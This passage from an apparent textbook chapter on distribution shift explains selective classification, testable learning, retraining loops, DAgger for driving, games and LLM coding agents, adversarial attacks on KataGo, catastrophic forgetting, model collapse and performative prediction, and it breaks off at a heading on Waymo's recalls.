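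Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains h on the old pairs. It then searches the class for another rule that agrees with h on every old input but disagrees on many new ones. It declines all inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new inputs. This works because the true rule is assumed to be in the class and agrees with h on the old pairs. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs, the true rule would be a candidate, and the search would continue.

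For n old pairs, n new inputs and a class with VC dimension d, set

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, h then declines at most a share ε of old inputs and wrongly answers at most 2ε of new ones. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, these limits are about 10 and 20 per cent. They are loose for so much data, but they hold for any new source. A class of networks that can fit every labelling of some set of 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, and reaching the same limits would take about 850 million labelled pairs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some classes need a number of pairs proportional to d/ε², compared with roughly d/ε when the source stays the same.

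The guarantee assumes that the labelling rule hasn't changed. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, errors and declined inputs together can't in general fall below the order of √η. Rejectron also needs a program that always finds the best-fitting rule in the class, which ordinary network training isn't guaranteed to find.

In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mixture that included capitals. A simplified variant of the algorithm was highly accurate on the letters it answered, and the letters it declined were mostly capitals. They warn against using the method where most of the declined inputs would come from one group of people, as could happen with photographs of faces.

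### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, seek a weaker guarantee so that the computation can finish in reasonable time. Their learner either rejects the whole batch of new inputs or accepts it and returns a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier's error on the new source is at most ε, with high probability. If the old and new inputs have the same distribution, it must accept, again with high probability, but it may reject a batch whose distribution has changed harmlessly.

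One of their tests compares moments, which are averages of products of the input numbers, such as x₁, x₁² or x₁x₂. The learner rejects a batch of new inputs if its moments differ too much from those of the old inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the old labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so when the moments match, its average is nearly the same on old and new inputs. If polynomials approximate the true rule well enough from above and below, a small error on old inputs therefore implies a small error on new ones.

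These guarantees exist only for certain classes of rules and certain training distributions. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest results for PQ learning, and *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first for neural networks. A halfspace is a rule that compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, as a single unit might. In the table, d is the number of inputs and s is the size of the rule. "Yes/no inputs" means that every combination of yes/no values is equally likely in training.

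| Class of rules | Training inputs | The learner can reject | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | Normally distributed | Whole batch | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Decision trees | Yes/no inputs | Whole batch | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded, with a further condition | Whole batch | Polynomial |
| Fixed number of halfspaces, combined | Log-concave, such as normal | Single inputs | Polynomial in d |
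| "Or" of several "and" conditions | Yes/no inputs | Single inputs | d^O(log² s) |

The times for rejecting single inputs assume constant error and rejection rates. The result for networks of sigmoid units, which have a smooth S-shaped output, also assumes that the weights stay within fixed limits.

The algorithm also works for deeper networks, but its running time is impractical. For ReLU-like units and bounded inputs, the running time grows as 2 to the power of about k√k × 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the number of layers of weights. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units, the size of one that memorised random labels, has k = 512 and t = 4. With ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 930,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm also fits its own polynomial-like predictor, which is competitive with the best network in the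 class, rather than certifying a network already trained.

The term λ from the first bound reappears whenever no rule is perfect on both sources. Klivans and colleagues prove that no batch-testing learner can avoid an error of the order of λ. The 2026 bound for PQ learning divides errors on old data by the share of old inputs that the learner may decline. Suppose the best rule for the old source and the best joint rule each get 1 per cent of old labels wrong, and the learner may decline 5 per cent of old inputs. The bound on wrong answers is then (0.01 + 0.01)/0.05, or 40 per cent, before adding the joint rule's error on new data.

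Assumptions about the training distribution also seem unavoidable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that without such assumptions, rejecting whole batches is computationally about as hard as rejecting single inputs. Both tasks are then believed to be intractable even for halfspaces. For halfspaces, the difficulty disappears if the learner can request the correct labels of inputs it chooses. It can make all these requests before it receives any new inputs, and it then needs to assume only that the correct rule is a halfspace, with no assumptions about either distribution.

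## Collecting new pairs and retraining

The hospital in Indiana can do more than measure its network's error or discard doubtful answers. It can label some of its own X-rays and train the network on them. The procedure is a loop:

1. Use the network and store the inputs it receives.
2. Ask an expert for the correct outputs for some of those inputs.
3. Keep part of the new pairs for testing and add the rest to the training pairs.
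4. Retrain the network, from scratch or from its existing weights.
5. Test it on the new test pairs and the old ones, then return to step 1.

Adding the pairs changes the training distribution itself. If a share m of the training pairs now comes from Indiana and the rest from New York, the training distribution is

P_train(x, y) = (1 − m) × P_NewYork(x, y) + m × P_Indiana(x, y)

Now every kind of image that Indiana can produce has some probability of appearing in training, so it lies inside the support. The guarantee for held-out tests applies again, as long as the test pairs are a random sample of Indiana's images.

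In the earlier example, a hidden instruction reversed the network's answer whenever the top left pixel was white, and no image from the first hospital could expose it. If the developer has 100,000 pairs from that hospital and adds 1,000 from a second one, where every image has the white pixel, the instruction raises the error on the new pairs from 5 to 95 per cent and the average training error by about 0.9 percentage points. Training can now lower the loss by removing the instruction. Similarly, if two rules agree across the old training range, a labelled input on which they differ counts against one of them.

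An effect of 0.9 points is small, though, and a network with limited capacity might fit the new images poorly if that makes it slightly more accurate on the old ones. Developers can prevent this by counting each new pair several times in the loss.

### Which inputs to label first

Labels cost money, so the hospital has to choose which images to send to its radiologists. A random sample is the safest start. It has the same mix of patients as the images the network receives in use, and the hospital can use part of it to estimate accuracy. But, like a small audit, it contains few rare cases.

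The hospital could instead label the images the network is uncertain about. A label helps most where the networks in an ensemble disagree, because it shows which of them are wrong, and helps little where they are all uncertain because the image is blurred. Selecting by disagreement misses mistakes that all the networks share. The selected images are also harder than average, so accuracy on them is a poor estimate of accuracy in general.

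A further option is to label inputs just past the edge of the training data, where competing rules start to separate. Aguilar and colleagues analyse this in their Proposition 2. Suppose two candidate rules are nearly the same on the training range, and the developer labels n inputs in a strip beyond it. The labels have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the root-mean-square difference between the two rules at the labelled inputs is d. The best test then identifies the right rule with probability

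Φ(√n × d / 2σ)

With 25 labelled points, a difference of 0.3 and noise of 0.2, the term in brackets is 5 × 0.3/0.4 = 3.75, and the probability is about 99.99 per cent. If the rules differed by only 0.01 within the training range, reaching the same probability would take at least 22,500 measurements there.

The strip has to be wide enough for the rules to separate. If their difference grows in proportion to the distance past the edge, doubling the width of the strip helps as much as labelling four times as many points. The sine and the polynomial from the earlier experiment separate slowly at first, differing by only about 0.1 at x = 4 and by 0.3 at about x = 4.45.

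Cleaner data within the range are no substitute for such points. When Aguilar and colleagues repeated their cross-validation test with noise levels from 0.001 to 1, its success rate stayed at about 80 per cent.

The proposition covers only a choice between two known rules. A third rule could match the right one throughout the strip and differ from it further out. Someone must also be able to get the labels. An astronomer can look for planets with slightly wider orbits, but a forecaster can't produce a cyclone slightly stronger than any on record.

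When a network takes many input numbers, its training data have edges in many directions, and covering them takes many training points. Aguilar and colleagues tested periodic functions of d variables and found that even a network with the right periodic inputs needed on the order of 4^d training points. That is 256 for four variables and about 65,000 for eight.

### When a model's errors change its inputs

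A driving network's answer affects the next camera image because it steers the car, whereas an X-ray network's answer has no effect on the next patient's X-ray. If the driving network steers slightly too far to the right, the next image shows the road from further right, and a few such errors can produce a view that no training image resembles.

Developers often build such systems by imitation learning, in which a model learns from demonstrations to reproduce an expert's behaviour. Each training pair is a situation and the expert's action in it. The trained model is called a policy because it assigns an action to every situation. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) count the ALVINN project at Carnegie Mellon University among the earliest successes. One version of its network, with only five units in its hidden layer, learned to steer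 a vehicle from images of 30 by 32 pixels.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, trains only on the expert's runs. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the demonstrations contain almost no examples of steering back to it. The learner's mistakes lead it into situations that the expert never showed.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give two bounds on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in the situations that the expert visits. Then

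learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

For an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10, or ten extra mistakes per run if the cost counts mistakes. The learner makes only about 0.1 mistakes per run while it is still in familiar situations, but each one could spoil up to 100 steps.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which errors do grow this way. In his example, a model predicts a sequence using its own previous prediction as an input, so one mistake makes every later prediction wrong until another mistake reverses it. With the same numbers, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of about 4.7 mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if the model always received the correct previous output.

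The second bound uses the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Suppose this rate is ε, and that one wrong action, followed by expert behaviour for the rest of the run, adds at most u to the total cost. Then

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε

With u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the first limit. The proof starts with a run controlled entirely by the expert, and the learner takes over one more step at a time. Each of the T handovers adds at most u, and only if the learner picks a different action from the expert, which happens at an average rate of ε.

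In the first bound, 0.001 is the error rate on demonstrations, which a developer can measure on held-out examples. In the second, it is the error rate on the learner's own runs, including the bad ones, and training on demonstrations alone doesn't guarantee a rate that low. A low u isn't guaranteed either. If a car goes over a cliff, no expert can recover, so u can be as large as T, and the second bound is then no better than the first.

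### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to lower the second rate. It works like this:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy on these pairs.
2. Let the current policy perform the task, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
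5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The learner controls the run while the expert supplies the labels. If the learner drifts to the right edge of the road, the expert labels that view "steer left", and the next policy has an example of how to recover. The expert can also take control for a share β of the steps, which keeps early policies from filling the collection with situations they can't recover from. The average β over all rounds must approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

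The guarantee concerns the best policy that DAgger finds. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one policy in the sequence has a loss on its own situations of at most

ε_N + a term of order 1/T

where ε_N is the lowest average loss that any single policy could achieve on the situations from all N rounds. If no available policy can copy the expert in all those situations, ε_N is large and the guarantee is weak. The proof assumes unlimited runs per round and a strongly convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped one with a single lowest point. Neural networks generally don't satisfy the second assumption, so for them the theorem is a motivation rather than a guarantee.

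Ross and colleagues tested the method in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering. The learner, a linear model much simpler than a neural network, set the steering five times a second from the colours of a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 pairs.

With plain imitation, more laps from the expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With SMILe, an earlier method that randomly switches between policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

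The cause of failure was even clearer in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator sometimes ended up right against one and stayed there, since no training pair showed how to get out. DAgger collected training pairs from those situations. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, halving the expert's share of control each round gave an average distance of 3,030 per stage, slightly more than the 2,980 from giving the imitator full control at once. Ross and colleagues suggest that the immediate handover filled the data with examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

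The gain was smaller on handwritten words, where a mistake only gave the model a wrong previous letter. A model trained with DAgger recognised 85.5 per cent of characters, one trained by plain imitation 83.6 per cent, and one that ignored the previous letter 82 per cent.

### Is interaction necessary?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain imitation can avoid the T² growth if it minimises the log loss, meaning the cross-entropy on the expert's actions.

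Their argument is about whole runs. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, its run is indistinguishable from one of the expert's. The probability that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, so the demonstrations do provide information about the learner's own runs. The learner loses nothing on a run without a disagreement and at most R, the largest total reward available, on a run with one. Its expected loss is therefore at most R times the probability of a disagreement.

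For an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, that probability is up to 0.1, and with R = 100 the limit is 10 again. The first bound still holds, but the assumption of a fixed error rate per step is too pessimistic for long runs. With log loss, the probability of a disagreement anywhere in a run falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, however long each one is. Longer runs contain more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step is lower. With probability at least 1 − δ,

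expert's reward − learner's reward ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. Suppose a run either succeeds or fails, so R = 1. With a million possible policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within one percentage point of the expert's. This holds for runs of ten steps or ten thousand. If each step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger. Foster and colleagues also prove that under these conditions no interactive method can do better in general.

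The result holds only if the learner's class contains the expert's policy and the learner uses one set of weights for all steps. With separate weights for each step, ln|Π| grows with T, and the quadratic growth returns when every step earns a reward. The expert must also be deterministic. If it acts partly at random, the loss falls only as 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² even for interactive methods.

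Foster and colleagues found that longer runs did not noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game Beamrider. The learner had the same architecture as the expert, so the first condition held by design. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, the loss did grow with length. They attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex as sequences get longer.

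These conditions help reconcile the theorem with the racing game. A linear rule for a 25-by-19-pixel image probably can't reproduce a human driver, so the class probably did not contain the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) examines this case for models that predict one token at a time. It compares the trained model with the best one in its class and proves that, for any next-token training objective, the guaranteed upper bound on the ratio of the trained model's error to the best model's must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

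The argument about whole runs doesn't help with robots whose actions can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle. A learner will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, so the probability of some disagreement in a run is close to 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error in such cases can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a stable system, where small disturbances die out by themselves.

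Their proof constructs two systems, each with its own expert, that can't be distinguished from the demonstrations alone. A smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert closely destabilises at least one of them. Doing nothing would keep both stable but would imitate the expert poorly. More complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this problem, as can expert data that are sufficiently spread out. If the system itself may be unstable, every method that only observes the expert is subject to exponential growth in error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) accordingly studies changes to the data and the policy rather than to the learning procedure.

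Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, question how Foster and colleagues measure the expert's effort. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, but an expert who corrects a learner doesn't have to label every step. Li and Zhang's version of DAgger asks for one label per run, at a randomly chosen step, and updates the policy immediately. Its guarantee is better than the one for plain imitation if a correction takes much less than R/u times as much effort as a demonstrated step, where R is the total reward available in a run and u is the most that one mistake can lose. If every step of a 1,000-step run earns 1 and a mistake loses at most 1, R/u is 1,000, so interaction is clearly attractive. If a single mistake can lose the whole reward, R/u is 1 and the advantage disappears.

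They also tested four simulated walking and running tasks. On several, the interactive method matched or beat plain imitation with half as many labels, though the gain was smaller on the easier tasks. Foster and colleagues had themselves expected interaction to help in practice, depending on the problem. The theorem does refute the claim that T² growth is unavoidable with plain imitation.

### DAgger for software agents

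A language model that repairs software faces the same problem as the kart. It searches files, edits code and runs tests over many turns, and an early mistake can leave it with a broken program unlike anything in a successful demonstration. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used DAgger to train two such agents, one with 4 billion weights and one with 8 billion. The teacher was another language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, so labeling took computing time instead of an expert's hours.

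Training used 2,338 real software problems with automatic tests. In each of five rounds, the agent and the teacher worked through 512 problems together. At every turn, a random draw decided whose action the program carried out. The chance of using the teacher's action was 100 per cent in the first round, 80 per cent in the second and 60 per cent from the third onwards. The teacher's action served as the label at every turn, even when the program carried out the agent's, and the agent trained on these labels. The researchers discarded runs that did not end in a valid submission.

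They compared this with three other methods. Plain imitation trained the agent on 684 of the teacher's runs whose solutions had passed the tests. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for passing the tests, on a smaller set of 293 problems. In on-policy distillation, the agent always acted for itself, and training moved its token probabilities towards the teacher's. A variant of their own method let the agent work alone for up to 40 turns before the teacher took over and finished.

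The table shows the percentage of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers used 466 of its 500 problems because the other 34 did not build in their setup.

| Training | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Plain imitation | 22.9 | 23.4 |
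| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Agent first, then teacher | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger's lead over the best of the three other methods is 3.9 points for the smaller agent and 3.6 for the larger one, or about 17 or 18 problems. The 95 per cent margin for a single score on 466 problems is about 4 points, so luck may account for part of the lead. On 100 held-out problems from the training collection, DAgger led by only 1 and 3 problems. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair, because that method used fewer and different problems.

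A second measurement tests the proposed cause more directly. Li and colleagues let the smaller agent work alone and measured how far its token probabilities differed from the teacher's in the situations it reached. With plain imitation, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The additional training on the teacher's runs made the agent less like the teacher in situations the agent itself reached, as the theory of compounding errors predicts.

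The teacher's early help also mattered. After about 3,000 training samples, the DAgger agent solved 20 of 100 benchmark problems, compared with 13 for on-policy distillation, whose agent had to start by working alone. With more samples, DAgger reached 26, while plain imitation peaked at 20.

This is a cautious version of DAgger. The teacher's share of turns never fell below 60 per cent, although the original theory requires it to approach zero on average. At that share, the chance that three given turns in a row are all the agent's is only 6.4 per cent, so the training data contain few long stretches of the agent's own mistakes. Both agents are also small by the standards of late 2026, and the method needs a stronger model as teacher. A leading model may have no such teacher, so the labels would have to come from people or some other way of finding the right action.

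## How far the effect of retraining reaches

After the hospital in Indiana retrains its network, a test on held-out Indiana X-rays measures how well the retraining worked there, but does not guarantee that the network will work at a third hospital. The network may have learned a general rule that it lacked before, or only how to handle images very similar to those in the new pairs. Either would give a low loss on the new pairs, so telling them apart requires testing the network on a new form of the same problem.

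The board game Go offers an unusually clear test of this, because researchers could attack the same program again after each repair.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network estimates who is winning and suggests moves, and a search uses both to examine possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

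KataGo trains on games against itself. Each input is a position, and the labels include the moves that KataGo's search ranked highest and the winner of the game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule against passing while a pass could still change the result. They then repeated the attack and found a different weakness.

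In the new strategy, KataGo's stones form a large ring, and KataGo lets the opponent surround and capture the whole ring. This cyclic attack won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and 72 per cent against the unpatched program even at ten million visits. The opponent otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. Human experts can copy its strategy without a computer's help.

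From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of the training games from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found other versions of it. The table combines results from Tseng and colleagues with two from the researchers' web pages, *Adversarial policies in Go* and *Beyond the Board*.

| KataGo network | Opponent | KataGo's visits | Games won by the opponent (%) |
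|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the new positions | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97 |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | No search | About 6 |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47 |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91 |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65 |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27 |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |

The second row shows that KataGo learned more than a list of positions, since it could now beat the original opponent in complete games even without searching. But each time the researchers trained the opponent further, the opponent found a ring that KataGo misjudged. The developer added positions from both opponents that had beaten the December 2023 network to the training data, but the May 2024 network still lost more than half its games to the next opponent.

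In the gift attack, which uses no ring, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can take one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. One of the network's inputs marks moves that are illegal for this reason, so KataGo had the information it needed. Training this opponent took 6 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

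Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, with nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest opponent and then trained the opponent against the improved KataGo. As in DAgger, the new training pairs came from situations where the current network was failing. The final network beat all the earlier opponents, but the last opponent won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separately trained opponent, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder.

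Almost all the successful attacks were again cyclic, but they differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. Human players find these differences minor, and the defence is about equally easy in every case.

The type of network doesn't seem to cause the weakness. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have learned a local test for whether a group is safe. But Tseng and colleagues trained a program of professional strength with a transformer instead, and it lost 78 per cent of its games to an opponent using the cyclic attack at 65,536 visits. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program playing against a copy of itself is unlikely to explore cyclic positions.

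Tseng and colleagues think more training of the same kind might be enough, because defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so they propose more efficient ways to generate a large and varied collection. They also suggest training against a population of different players, or updating the program while an attack is under way. Their paper doesn't demonstrate that any of these methods works, and they conclude that a robust Go program will probably need significant design changes.

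Unlike with KataGo, nobody searches for the X-rays that a hospital's network gets wrong, so retraining that covers most of the common cases may serve the hospital well for years. The Go experiments were a harsher test of whether the network had learned the general rule, and it mostly had not.

### Forgetting

Retraining can also damage correct answers. In an earlier example, training a linear model on the input (1, 2) with label 5 set its two weights to (1, 2). Training it next on only a new pair, the input (1, 0) with label 3, changes just the first weight, from 1 to 3. The model's answer for the new input is now right, but its answer for the old input has gone from 5 to 7. Training on both pairs together leads to the weights (3, 1), which fit both.

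In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in a small network that learned first to add one to a number and then to add two. They called it catastrophic interference, though most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. Both sets of answers depend on the same weights, and the loss on the new pairs does not penalize errors on the old ones.

The most direct way to keep a network from losing old skills during retraining is to mix old training pairs into the new set. In the nine-round experiment, 18 per cent of the games were against the attacker. The rest were ordinary self-play, which Tseng and colleagues included to preserve the program's general skill. KataGo's developer took far less risk and started well under 1 per cent of games from the special positions.

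Sometimes the old pairs are no longer available, for example because a hospital may not share its patients' images. A developer can then penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, minimises

loss on new pairs + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old answers depend on weight i, and λ sets the balance between old and new. An even simpler method averages the weights from before and after retraining. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reported in 2022 that this improved an image model's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and also improved its accuracy on ImageNet.

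### Distorted features

A network pre-trained on varied data often has features that would work for inputs well beyond a developer's own pairs, and retraining can spoil them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared updating all of a pre-trained network's weights with updating only its last layer. Across ten tests, updating all the weights made the network on average 2 percentage points more accurate on familiar data but 7 points less accurate on unfamiliar data than updating only the last layer.

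A network with one feature is enough to see why. Let its output be

v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where pre-training has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, which suits the new task, and the correct rule is 2(x₁ + x₂). The last-layer weight v is new and starts at zero. In every new training pair x₂ is zero, so take the input (1, 0) with label 2.

If training changes only v, then v ends at 2 and the rule is right for every input. If training changes all the weights in small steps, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 2, at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The weight b₂ stays at 1 because no training pair involves it, so the network outputs 1.25 instead of 2 for the input (0, 1). The training loss is zero in both cases.

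Kumar and colleagues recommended training the last layer first and then all the weights. The loss is already low when the second stage begins, so the features change less. This method scored about 1 point higher than ordinary retraining on familiar data and about 10 points higher on unfamiliar data. The networks they tested are now old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age. By the same mechanism, retraining a well pre-trained network on a narrow set of new pairs can make it worse on everything those pairs leave out, so collecting more pairs doesn't always help.

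### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

More recent work on forgetting has focused on language models and on how imitation and reinforcement learning differ. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that, among models with similar scores on a new task, those that learned it by reinforcement lost less of their earlier ability than those that learned it by imitation.

The explanation starts from the fact that most tasks have many acceptable answers. In one small experiment, a network had to name any even digit when shown an image of an even digit. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 it gives "4" a probability of 0.30, "0" a probability of 0.01, and divides the rest among wrong answers. Under reinforcement learning the network samples its own answers, so "4" is rewarded about thirty times as often as "0", and training mostly makes an already likely answer more likely. If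 the network instead imitates a demonstrator who happens to answer "0" for every even digit, it also solves the task but has to change much more.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old measures the change. Keeping the old relative probabilities of the correct answers gives ln(1/0.31), or about 1.2, while moving all the probability to "0" gives ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot, regardless of the training method. When they chose demonstrations that minimized the divergence, models trained by imitation forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning.

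So something other than the reward may protect old abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), which compared the methods on Llama and Qwen models, similarly attributes the advantage to training on the model's own recent answers rather than to other parts of the algorithm. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea without any reward. A copy of the model with a demonstration in its prompt acts as teacher to a copy without one, and the second copy learns on answers it wrote itself. The paper reports less forgetting than with plain imitation, and better results on the new task.

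All this helps only if the model sometimes produces an acceptable answer already, or can do so after reading a demonstration. A model that gives the right answer almost no probability will practically never sample it, so a large change is unavoidable. Most of these experiments also used models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Wrong, missing and self-made labels

If the new labels contain errors, the effect depends largely on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose 1,000 similar X-rays all show pneumonia, and a careless clerk records 200 of them as healthy at random. The network's loss is lowest when it gives pneumonia a probability of 0.8, so its answer is still "pneumonia". But if the hospital's radiologists don't recognise this form of the disease and label all 1,000 X-rays as healthy, the network learns to call such patients healthy. More X-rays labelled by the same radiologists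 make it more certain, and a held-out test that uses their labels will count its wrong answers as right.

The model's own predictions can also determine which labels are missing. A bank might lend only to applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 80 per cent. If the model predicts 90 per cent for a group whose true rate is 60, the bank will soon see the defaults, and retraining will correct the error. If it predicts 60 per cent for a group whose true rate is 90, the bank turns them away and never sees whether they would have repaid, so retraining leaves the error in place. To find underestimates like this, the bank has to lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse.

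A network can also label new inputs itself, with almost no effort. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the score for pneumonia is p − y, where p is the network's output probability and y is the label. If the label is p itself, the slope is zero and training changes nothing. If the network rounds an output of 0.7 up to a label of 1, training pushes the output higher, whether or not the patient has pneumonia.

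A network trained on its own labels therefore needs some correct information from outside. A proof checker or a set of software tests can supply it by discarding wrong answers. The learned judge in the chess experiment did this too, but less reliably. KataGo's self-play also has an outside check, because the rules of Go determine who won each game. But that check corrects a mistake only if the opponent exploits it, and neither copy of KataGo had learned to attack a ring.

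The problem gets worse when each model trains on the output of the one before. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this as "model collapse", in which rare cases gradually disappear. The simplest example is to fit a normal distribution to 100 numbers, draw 100 new numbers from the fit, and repeat. The standard fit underestimates the variance by 1 per cent on average each time, so after 100 rounds the average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent of the original.

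Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this collapse happens because the old data are discarded in each round. They proved that, for linear regression, the added error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace the old. If each round's data are instead added to all the earlier data, including the original real pairs, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its value after one round. This suggests that keeping the old data can prevent collapse, but it doesn't make the model's own labels any more correct.

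### When deployment changes the next data

The bank's model affects which labels it collects. A model can also change the inputs or the right answers themselves. Suppose a navigation app predicts the travel time on a road, drivers avoid the road if the prediction is long, and the true time in minutes is

45 − 0.5 × prediction

If the app predicts 20 minutes, too many drivers come and the trip takes 35. After retraining on that result, it predicts 35, and the trip takes 27.5. Further rounds give predictions of 27.5, 31.25 and 29.4, and they settle at 30. If drivers react three times as strongly, so that the true time is 75 − 1.5 × prediction, a prediction of 30 would still be correct. But starting from 20, retraining changes the prediction to 45, then 7.5, then 63.75, and the errors keep growing.

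*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives general conditions for the first outcome. Repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and the data depend weakly enough on the model. The resulting model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. Another model might do better on the data that its use would produce, but retraining alone won't find it.

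### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, has had to repair a system in daily use on public roads. Its federal filings record what happened after each repair. Waymo describes the repairs there as software updates and doesn't mention retraining, so the filings are less direct evidence of the effect of retraining than the Go experiments are.

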